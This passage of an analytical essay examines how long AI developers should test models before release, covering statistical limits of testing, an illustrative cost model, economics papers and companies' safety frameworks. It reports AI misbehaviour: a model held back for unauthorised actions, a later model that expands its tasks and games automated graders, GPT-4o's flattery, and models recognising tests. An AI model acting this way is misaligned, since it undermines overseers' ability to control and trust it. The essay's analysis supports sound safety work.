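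Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He feared that OpenAI was starting to treat concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that the worry about GPT-2 looks silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew what the model would do, and a gradual release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop.

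OpenAI released the GPT-4o update seven weeks after Brundage's criticism. Its decision was much like the one he had warned about, though the danger was far milder. The testers who felt uneasy had to justify a delay, and they had no numbers to counter the good trial results.

OpenAI can reply that it had to justify a release when a model posed a catastrophic risk that the company had named in advance. Under the rules it described in 2024, it wouldn't release a model that posed a high risk of, for example, helping people make biological weapons unless safeguards reduced that risk. For other dangers, doubters had to justify a delay. OpenAI partly conceded to Brundage's view when it promised to let testers' judgement block a launch.

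### Large jumps between models

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI would do this, because some of its new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. thezvi writes that GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, among other models, may already have been such large jumps, and expects existing precautions to stop working at some future jumps.

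The long-running model supports Trager's point, because its persistence defeated controls that had been adequate for earlier models. Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, is another example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Watching people use models that lack this ability reveals fairly little about what they will do with it.

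OpenAI concedes some of this, since it wrote in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It could also reply that holding models back makes the jumps larger for the public, which has to adjust to three models' worth of change at once if a developer releases only every third model. That is a good reason to release often if the worry is whether society can keep up, but frequent releases don't make old safeguards work on a new model.

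It's also hard to know beforehand whether a step is small. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle". Afterwards, it concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

### Experimenting on the public

Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He told Nolan that gradual releases could expose the world to harmful abilities before developers had dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it.

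The comparison with other industries is too strong. Drug companies test medicines on successively larger groups of people, and doctors keep discovering side effects after a drug goes on sale. But volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. The people who used GPT-4o that April weekend hadn't agreed to try an altered model, and OpenAI hadn't announced the change. Opt-in trials would answer this objection for users, but not for outsiders whom a release might harm.

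Outside testers can also find faults before a model reaches the public. In July 2026, Altman said that American officials had examined GPT-5.6 before its wider release and found problems, and that OpenAI made "many changes" during the process, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He didn't say what the problems were, so it isn't clear whether ordinary use would have revealed them too.

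Releases also have effects that have little to do with safety lessons. thezvi argues that the main effect of releasing ChatGPT was to set off a huge increase in interest in AI and spending on it. Brockman told Stratechery that he saw the launch as a way to get OpenAI's computer systems working under real demand before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI may still have learned about safety from ChatGPT, but if a release speeds up the race between companies, they all have less time to apply what they learn.

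### When the argument works

A developer can learn safely from a release if it can see failures, reverse them and act on them, and if the next model isn't too different from the last.

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was on their screens, and OpenAI could detect the hackers because they were using its computers. Other failures are harder to see. A person using a model to plan a biological attack has good reason to hide it, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't see what anyone does with them. A failure is easy to reverse only if the problem is in the model itself. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o in a day, but restoring an old model wouldn't stop an epidemic that someone had used the new one to start.

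Acting on failures has to include being willing to stop. thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but says it works only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". A company that repairs each fault and always releases the next model on schedule isn't doing this. In 2023, OpenAI promised to change its plans if the risks grew too large, but named no event that would trigger a change. In 2026, however, it paused work on its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

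### Mass release or limited use

The number of users a developer needs to learn about a failure depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behaviour through limited use by its own staff, but it needed a very large number of users to estimate how many show signs of psychosis. But the small GPT-4o trial failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the new version, so a larger trial with the same measurements might well have produced the same result.

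For models with dangerous abilities, the argument therefore supports limited, closely monitored use much better than it supports immediate mass release. OpenAI did something like this with Astra. It planned to make the model widely available, but at first it let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to get access later. This gives defenders some of the time Brockman wanted for them without giving attackers the same help. OpenAI had suggested a similar approach in 2024, comparing it to how security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the software's owner has had time to fix it.

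Altman still thinks that wider use is necessary. According to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*, he wrote in September 2026 that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world", but also said that OpenAI was slowing down work on the models after Astra. He has a point about wider use, because selected testers aren't typical of the public. A trial among cybersecurity professionals can reveal a lot about hacking, but very little about what a lonely teenager will ask a chatbot.

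## How long to study a model before releasing it

Almost everyone accepts that testing finds some faults and that delay has drawbacks. They disagree about how much, and part of that disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. Statistics can show how much a series of tests that find no faults proves, and a simple calculation can show when another day of testing stops being worth the delay.

### The rule of three

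A model that never fails in 100,000 tests may still have a fault too rare to have come up. If it fails with probability r on each test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − r)^n. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons who had never seen a disastrous complication of an operation. If 300 patients have come through safely, the true risk could still be 1%.

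After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users used the model once a week, up to 36,000 failures a week would remain possible. Lowering that limit to one a week would take 3.6 billion tests without a failure, or almost a century of testing at 100,000 a day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites 1993 work by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

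The figure of 36,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. Two common methods that assume no prior knowledge give best guesses of about 12,000 and 6,000 failures a week from the same failure-free tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may lead to worse decisions. It recommends stating what one believed before the tests and why.

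The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 1,000 questions and reword each one 100 times, they may have closer to 1,000 independent tests than 100,000. With 1,000, the ceiling rises to 3.6 million failures a week. The rule also assumes that testers recognise failures and agree on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries in much the same way, but repeats the estimate under three definitions of failure, ranging from one that covers only harmful answers to one that also includes gibberish.

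Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. If they left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model failed on one in a hundred of those requests, it would fail 120,000 times a week. That is more than three times the supposed maximum, and no amount of testing on the other requests would reveal it. Malicious users make the problem worse because they search for requests that produce failures and then repeat them.

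### Better tests or more tests

Ruling out common faults takes relatively few tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that. But if a model fails only once in 100,000 tries, even 100,000 clean tests are weak evidence that it is safer than a model that fails twice as often. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for ever larger test sets.

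One alternative is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% against a safe one. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test questions. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both models would be useless for telling them apart.

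Testers can also estimate how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, even if the model answered it well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities to forecast the worst cases in a much larger number of uses. This takes far fewer queries than waiting for failures to happen, but the test questions still have to resemble the ones users will ask.

### When new kinds of failure stop appearing

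A developer can usually repair a failure it has seen, so it most needs to know how likely it is to meet a new kind. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method based on the number of species seen exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions have produced eight kinds of failure once each, his method puts the chance of a new kind in the next session at about 8 in 1,000.

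If developers check such an estimate every day and stop testing at the first good result, they will sometimes stop too early because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) corrects for this with an upper bound that developers can check after every test, stopping once it falls below a level they chose in advance. On records of real sessions with AI coding assistants, this method gave tighter bounds than simple versions of Good's method.

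The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same mix as real ones, although Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the mix differs in a known way. Someone must also be able to tell whether each failure is new. The bound covers how often new failures occur, regardless of severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a badly named file. A developer still has to decide what rate is low enough, which depends on the harm a failure would do and the downsides of further delay.

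### The cost of another day

A simple model can put those costs together. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate for any real AI system. It needs seven quantities:

- b is the cost of each day of delay.
- p is the chance that the AI model has a serious flaw.
- L is the daily rate at which testing finds such a flaw, if testing can find it at all.
- q is the chance that the flaw shows only in real use.
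- h is the harm the flaw does each day after release, until someone finds it.
- m is the daily rate at which people find the flaw after release.
- C is the harm that nobody can undo, however quickly they find the flaw.

After release, a flaw lasts 1/m days on average, so a flaw that gets through does h/m + C of harm in total. If the developer tests for T days, the expected cost of delay and harm together is

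bT + p[q + (1 − q)e^(−LT)](h/m + C).

Each extra day costs the same, but prevents less harm than the day before, because testing has probably already found whatever it was going to find. The developer should stop when another day would prevent only as much harm as it costs. That happens at

T = (1/L) ln[p(1 − q)L(h/m + C)/b],

or at zero if the result is negative.

In this example, each day of delay counts as 1 unit of harm, and the model has a 20% chance of having a flaw. If there is a flaw, testers take 20 days on average to find it (L = 0.05). After release, the flaw does 20 units of harm a day, and people find it in five days on average (m = 0.2).

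| Assumption | Best testing time | Chance of a remaining flaw at release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing can find any flaw, and all harm stops once people find it | 0 days | 20% |
| The same, plus 1,000 units of irreversible harm | 48 days | 1.8% |
| The same irreversible harm, but half of flaws show only in use | 34 days | 12% |

If there is no irreversible harm, the supporters of early release are barely right. The first day of testing has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that would do 100 units of harm, so on average it prevents one unit of harm, which exactly equals the one unit lost by testing for that day. If the flaw did 40 units of harm a day instead of 20, the best testing time would be 14 days.

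The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to wait. If the developer tested for only a week, about as long as some testers reportedly had with o3, there would still be a 14% chance of an undiscovered flaw. But the best testing time grows slowly as the potential harm increases, and would be 184 days even if the irreversible harm were a million units. A much longer delay would need another justification, for example that developers don't yet know how to repair the flaws they find. This calculation is based on the assumption that they can repair them immediately and for free.

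Flaws that show only in use shorten the best testing time to 34 days, because testers can't find the flaws behind half of the danger. Supporters of learning from use would expect this, but the release is also much more dangerous than before. Opponents of early release can fairly say that a model with a 12% chance of a serious flaw shouldn't go to everyone, and that a small pilot could expose some of those flaws with a fraction of the harm.

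The formula assumes that the developer will release the model eventually, and gives the best time to do it. Releasing the model at all is worthwhile only if it stays useful for long enough. In the 48-day case, it must bring its one unit of benefit a day until at least day 68, counting from the start of testing. If half of flaws show only in use, it must stay useful until at least day 164. Companies often replace their models within months, so some models may not be worth releasing.

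If testers found flaws twice as fast, the best study time in the 48-day case would fall to 31 days, and the chance of a remaining flaw would fall to 0.9%. As testing gets slower, the best time at first rises, up to about 81 days. But if testing is so slow that finding the flaw would take 1,000 days on average, the best time is zero, because the tests aren't worth waiting for.

### What economists have found

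Economists have studied the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn whether a technology will cause a disaster simply by waiting, since each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. They also assume that faster adoption doesn't teach people more, and that some industries can't switch back once they adopt the technology. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

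In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the new technology couldn't give it up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress is a reason to go slower here because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage would be small, faster progress is a reason to adopt more quickly.

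These decades-long delays depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only by waiting. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance of one only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a case in which people discover harm by using AI, and wider use makes the discovery more likely. If they can also stop using it, they have a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage per period. Without learning, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can stop before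 the second, it is worth trying at anything up to 40%. This assumes that the damage ends when people stop using AI.

When adoption can't be reversed, people who would have adopted AI anyway should slow down, while people who would have refused it may want to try a little. Gans contrasts learning from public use with "lab learning", where evidence comes without any public use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Lab learning never makes faster adoption worthwhile. He thinks it suits products such as drugs and buildings, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology.

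Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have also changed their minds about who should decide. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they found that neither compulsory testing nor government approval was enough to produce the best outcome for society. Compulsory testing combined with legal liability came close if the tests were cheap. In a new version of the paper (2026), they conclude that a regulator can reach the best outcome by requiring a limited trial when the risk is uncertain enough, then approving or withdrawing the model based on the results.

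In the 2026 version, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't see what they believe. Making them pay for damage doesn't work well, because an optimist expects to pay very little. If the regulator instead adjusted a tax to each developer's stated beliefs, developers would pretend to be pessimists in order to pay less. Requiring the regulator's approval before release avoids both problems. In the paper's model, a trial has no value if nobody can reverse a release, so the regulator should allow the AI models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

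This result in favour of approval relies on a generous assumption. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's own beliefs about the risk, so a regulator who overestimates the risk would still count as making the right decision. They mention regulatory capture but don't model it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A company does no harm by expanding more slowly than the cap allows, since it may be holding back because of bad news that only it has. The regulator still has to work out where it would set the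 cap if it ran the technology itself, which requires judging the benefits and dangers. None of these papers gives a number of days for testing a particular model.

### Rivals, defenders and unknown odds

The delay model has one developer and no competitors. If a rival is about to release a similar model with the same flaw, much of the harm will happen whatever the developer does. Suppose the rival's model would cause 90% of the harm anyway. The developer could then prevent only the other 10%, and counting that harm alone reduces the best testing time from 48 days to two.

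But people can also use the rival's model while they wait, so they lose less from the delay too. If the rival supplies 90% of the benefit as well as 90% of the harm, the best time for society is 48 days again. The best time for the company is different, because it loses customers to the rival, even though those customers lose almost nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a more detailed model of open-weights releases to weigh the yearly loss from delay against the harm avoided. It accounts for the similar abilities people can get elsewhere in the meantime.

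Some models also prevent harm, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals do. If that raised the loss from delay to five units a day, the best testing time in the 48-day case would be 16 days. The developer could also give defenders the model first, as OpenAI did with Astra. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to compare this with a general release, and applies the game to Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. Early access for defenders did better than general release across the range of costs it examined. The advantage depended on how much more capable the new model was than the old one, not on its absolute capability.

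A bigger weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. With the other numbers from the 48-day case unchanged, someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw should test for two days, while an estimate of 50% would call for 66 days. Much of the public argument about release could be a disagreement about this probability, and clean test results can't resolve it if the tests would miss that kind of flaw. People are also guessing about the size of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that even a small chance of very large damage is a reason to wait longer when adoption is hard to reverse.

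Finally, the model adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If a company bears all the losses from delay but only a tenth of the harm, testing for two days is best for the company, although 48 days would be best for society. Even the 48-day figure lets a benefit to one person offset an equal harm to another, and the people who gain from an early release may not be the ones who get hurt.

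## Setting the standard a model must meet

Someone has to decide which results are good enough for a model to be released, however long a company studies it. There are six main kinds of standard, and a model can easily pass one and fail another.

Suppose a company has built a model that can help amateurs break into small businesses' computer networks. In a trial, 30% of amateurs succeed with this model, 25% with the company's previous model, 29% with the best rival model (already on sale), and 5% with only a search engine. These figures and the limits in the table are made up.

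| Kind of standard | Rule in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Strong safeguards if more than 20% succeed | Release only with strong safeguards |
| Absolute limit on risk | At most 150 break-ins a year by people using the model | Passes if no more than 500 amateurs a year try |
| Marginal risk | At most 2 percentage points above existing tools | Passes |
| No worse than the previous model | At most 25% succeed | Fails |
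| Safety case | A convincing argument that release is safe enough | Depends on the argument |
| Process standard | Run the trial and record the results | Passes |

### Thresholds and limits on risk

A capability threshold is a trigger for stronger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend an "if-then" rule that sets measurable levels for both the model's ability and the safeguards. For example, if more than 20% of amateurs succeed at a dangerous task with the model's help, the company's filters must stop 99.9% of requests for this kind of help. A company can apply such a rule without guessing how many criminals will use its model. But the rule covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, and it depends on a good trial. If the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, they might measure a true success rate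 of 30% as 15%, which wouldn't trigger the stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to leave a safety margin.

An absolute limit, or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of a given harm that a company or regulator will accept. For large airliners, regulators generally want any one kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If a company writes its limit down, outsiders can argue about whether it is right and see if the company later loosens it.

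The risk is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail, but nobody knows whether 50 or 5,000 amateurs would use the model in the example to attack a business. Fifty would mean 15 break-ins a year and 5,000 would mean 1,500, so it is unclear whether the model would exceed the limit of 150.

### Comparisons with other models

Unlike an absolute limit, a marginal-risk standard excludes attacks that would have happened anyway. The model in the example passes the marginal-risk standard because it adds only one percentage point to the best rival's success rate.

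The problem with this comparison is that each more dangerous release raises the baseline. If ten companies in turn each released a model with a success rate one point higher than the last, the rate would rise from 29% to 39%, and every release would pass. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken everyone's standards over time.

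A fixed point of comparison avoids this. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. If the company in the example used the search engine as its fixed point, the added risk would be 25 points instead of one. It also matters whether the existing tool will stay available, since a rival might fix its hosted model next week.

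A company can also require a new model to be no riskier than its previous one. This rule is easy to apply and explain. But if it covers abilities, it will block almost every new model, because companies build new models to be more capable. If it covers only behaviour, such as how often the model obeys harmful requests, it can fail to account for the greater damage a more capable model does each time it obeys.

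A new model may also be better in some ways and worse in others. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a problem he had thought models no longer had. To call such a model "no worse", someone must first decide how much each change matters.

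### Following the right steps

A process standard requires a company to take certain steps, whatever the results. General risk-management standards work this way, with stages for planning and for identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most of the AI versions were written before general-purpose models and cover systems built for one narrow task.

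An auditor can check whether a company followed the required safety steps without first settling how much risk is acceptable. But a company can follow them all and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI reviewed its flattering GPT-4o update in several ways and still launched it. Anthropic's newest rule has a similar weakness. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A fixed wait gives staff time to find problems, but it doesn't determine which problems should extend it.

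### A safety case and how it could fail

In a safety case, a company has to connect its evidence to a claim about safety. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers typically use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The example below relies on safeguards, and its figures are made up.

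The company claims that people using its new model will commit fewer than one serious break-in a year that they couldn't have committed without it. Its argument has three steps, each with its own evidence.

- About 10,000 people a year will ask the model for help with a break-in. The company bases this on its monitoring of the previous model.
- The safeguards will stop all but ten of them. Testers tried to get past the safeguards 10,000 times and succeeded ten times.
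- One in 20 of the people who get help will carry out a break-in they couldn't have managed alone. This figure comes from a trial with amateurs.

Ten people multiplied by one in 20 gives an average of half a break-in a year, so the claim seems to hold. The company also offers a security audit as evidence that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

The assumptions behind these figures are a bigger weakness than the chance of a lucky test result. Ten successes in 10,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 17 in 10,000, which would still mean only 0.85 break-ins a year. But a better model may attract more criminals, and 30,000 requests a year instead of 10,000 would mean 1.5 break-ins a year at the measured rate.

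The multiplication also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than the amateurs in the trial, but skilled and determined people are the most likely to get past. If half of those who got past could use the model's help to do something new, there would be five break-ins a year. If someone published a trick like the Morse code one that worked on GPT-4, perhaps 1,000 people would get past the safeguards before the company fixed it. At the original rate of one in 20, that would lead to 50 break-ins.

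The calculation would leave out some failures. A criminal might split a request into ten harmless-looking questions, a kind of attack that neither the monitoring nor the testing covered. If someone stole the model, the figure for the safeguards would be irrelevant.

A reviewer can challenge each of these steps, which she couldn't do if the company announced only that the model had passed. But the company chooses the evidence, and may not look very hard for evidence against itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to agree on ways to attack safety cases for very capable models by the time anyone first uses those models. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would particularly weaken safety cases that rely on a model's good behaviour.

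### What the companies' own rules require

The leading developers rely mainly on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at either level, and also during development for Critical models.

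Reaching a level therefore doesn't rule out release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and released it with restrictions on its hacking abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI judges whether such safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also left itself a way to loosen the rules. It said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

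Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, the company said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a relevant level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3, in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company now promises to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to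 avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This argument applies marginal-risk reasoning to companies instead of models. It is reasonable if the rival really is about to release something just as dangerous and the careful company can use its position to make the industry safer. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and a promise that lapses then does little to protect the public. Each company can also point to another as its reason for going ahead.

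Amodei thinks competition can raise standards too. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also accepts that commercial competition tends to lower standards, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

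### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best answer to every question from its competitors would have scored 54%, so part of the problem is that companies haven't adopted each other's good ideas. They could gain the most from doing so in decision-making, where the median was 20% and the best answers combined would score 75%. They could gain the least in risk analysis, where the best answers combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good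 methods.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurement, so careful readers could disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. To address the danger of losing control of a model, companies typically described planned research instead of safeguards they would use.

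The companies also kept a lot of discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audits. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

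The grades are for documents, so a careless company could outscore a careful one whose framework is poorly written. Stelling and colleagues accept that the scoring involved judgement. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of their co-authors, and someone who preferred flexible rules would have chosen different ones. Anthropic was scored before it dropped the pause promise from its policy.

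Companies can write vague frameworks in good faith, because they can't specify safeguards for abilities they haven't seen. But they may also want to avoid fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and violations are harder to catch when the framework is vague.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had behaved in unauthorised ways, after the company's researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

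OpenAI's decision would probably have surprised someone who had read its published rules, although they could have foreseen the reason for it. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had already released the previous Astra at the Critical level, so a reader would have expected it to release the next version with similar restrictions. However, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. Neither that promise nor the 2025 framework set a rate of unauthorised actions above which OpenAI would hold a model back, so a reader could not tell whether a model that strays outside its task once in 1,000 attempts was fit for release.

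OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. Mowshowitz wrote that Astra "once again, seems pretty misaligned to me", partly because it often expands its task and aims for what an automated grader will reward. This is his impression, not a measurement, and he also calls the model highly useful for some work. Without results for both models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was better behaved or OpenAI had accepted behavior it rejected in September.

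### What Anthropic is waiting for

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. This pause is separate from its six-week training delay, and the reported conditions for ending them differ. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the release pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful behaviour. Scripps News describes the aim more loosely, as ensuring that safety and security keep up with development. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the end of the training delay depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

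None of these conditions includes a test that an outsider could apply. Better systems for flagging harmful behaviour could mean catching twice as many incidents, or catching the same number in an hour instead of a day. Anthropic could reasonably end the pause after either improvement, and a critic could reasonably say the pause had ended too early.

The published policy wouldn't have helped anyone predict the pause. Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training at danger thresholds nine months earlier, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It had also kept releasing models in the months before the announcement, including updates to its most capable ones. According to Scripps News, Amodei described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger, so even a policy with danger thresholds wouldn't have predicted it.

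Anthropic was therefore more cautious in November than its rules required. This reflects well on its judgement, since the delays were expensive and came less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But a company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

### Perplexity as a common threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measurement that every developer could use to set thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means better predictions. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that wasn't in its training data and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that came next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

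GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set that OpenAI drew from its own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model with a score of about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

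He proposes limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would agree not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One condition for crossing them could be having a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI repeated the idea on 30 November, proposing thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations.

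The proposal has an advantage over a list of dangerous abilities because developers don't have to guess which ability will appear next. It also improves on limits on computing power. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a much better model with the same number of chips, and the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

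The main objection is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Developers then make models more capable through further training and by letting them reason for longer, neither of which lowers the score. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, the limit would hardly have affected OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

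Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 open-weights reasoning models from an 18-month period and used each one's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weights models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

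On these figures, models would progress about as much in two years under a cap as in one year without it. That slowdown might be useful, but models' abilities would still grow while researchers improved their monitoring. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies neatly to the leading companies' closed models. Developers would also put more effort into the kinds of training a cap didn't cover, so progress might be faster than he estimates.

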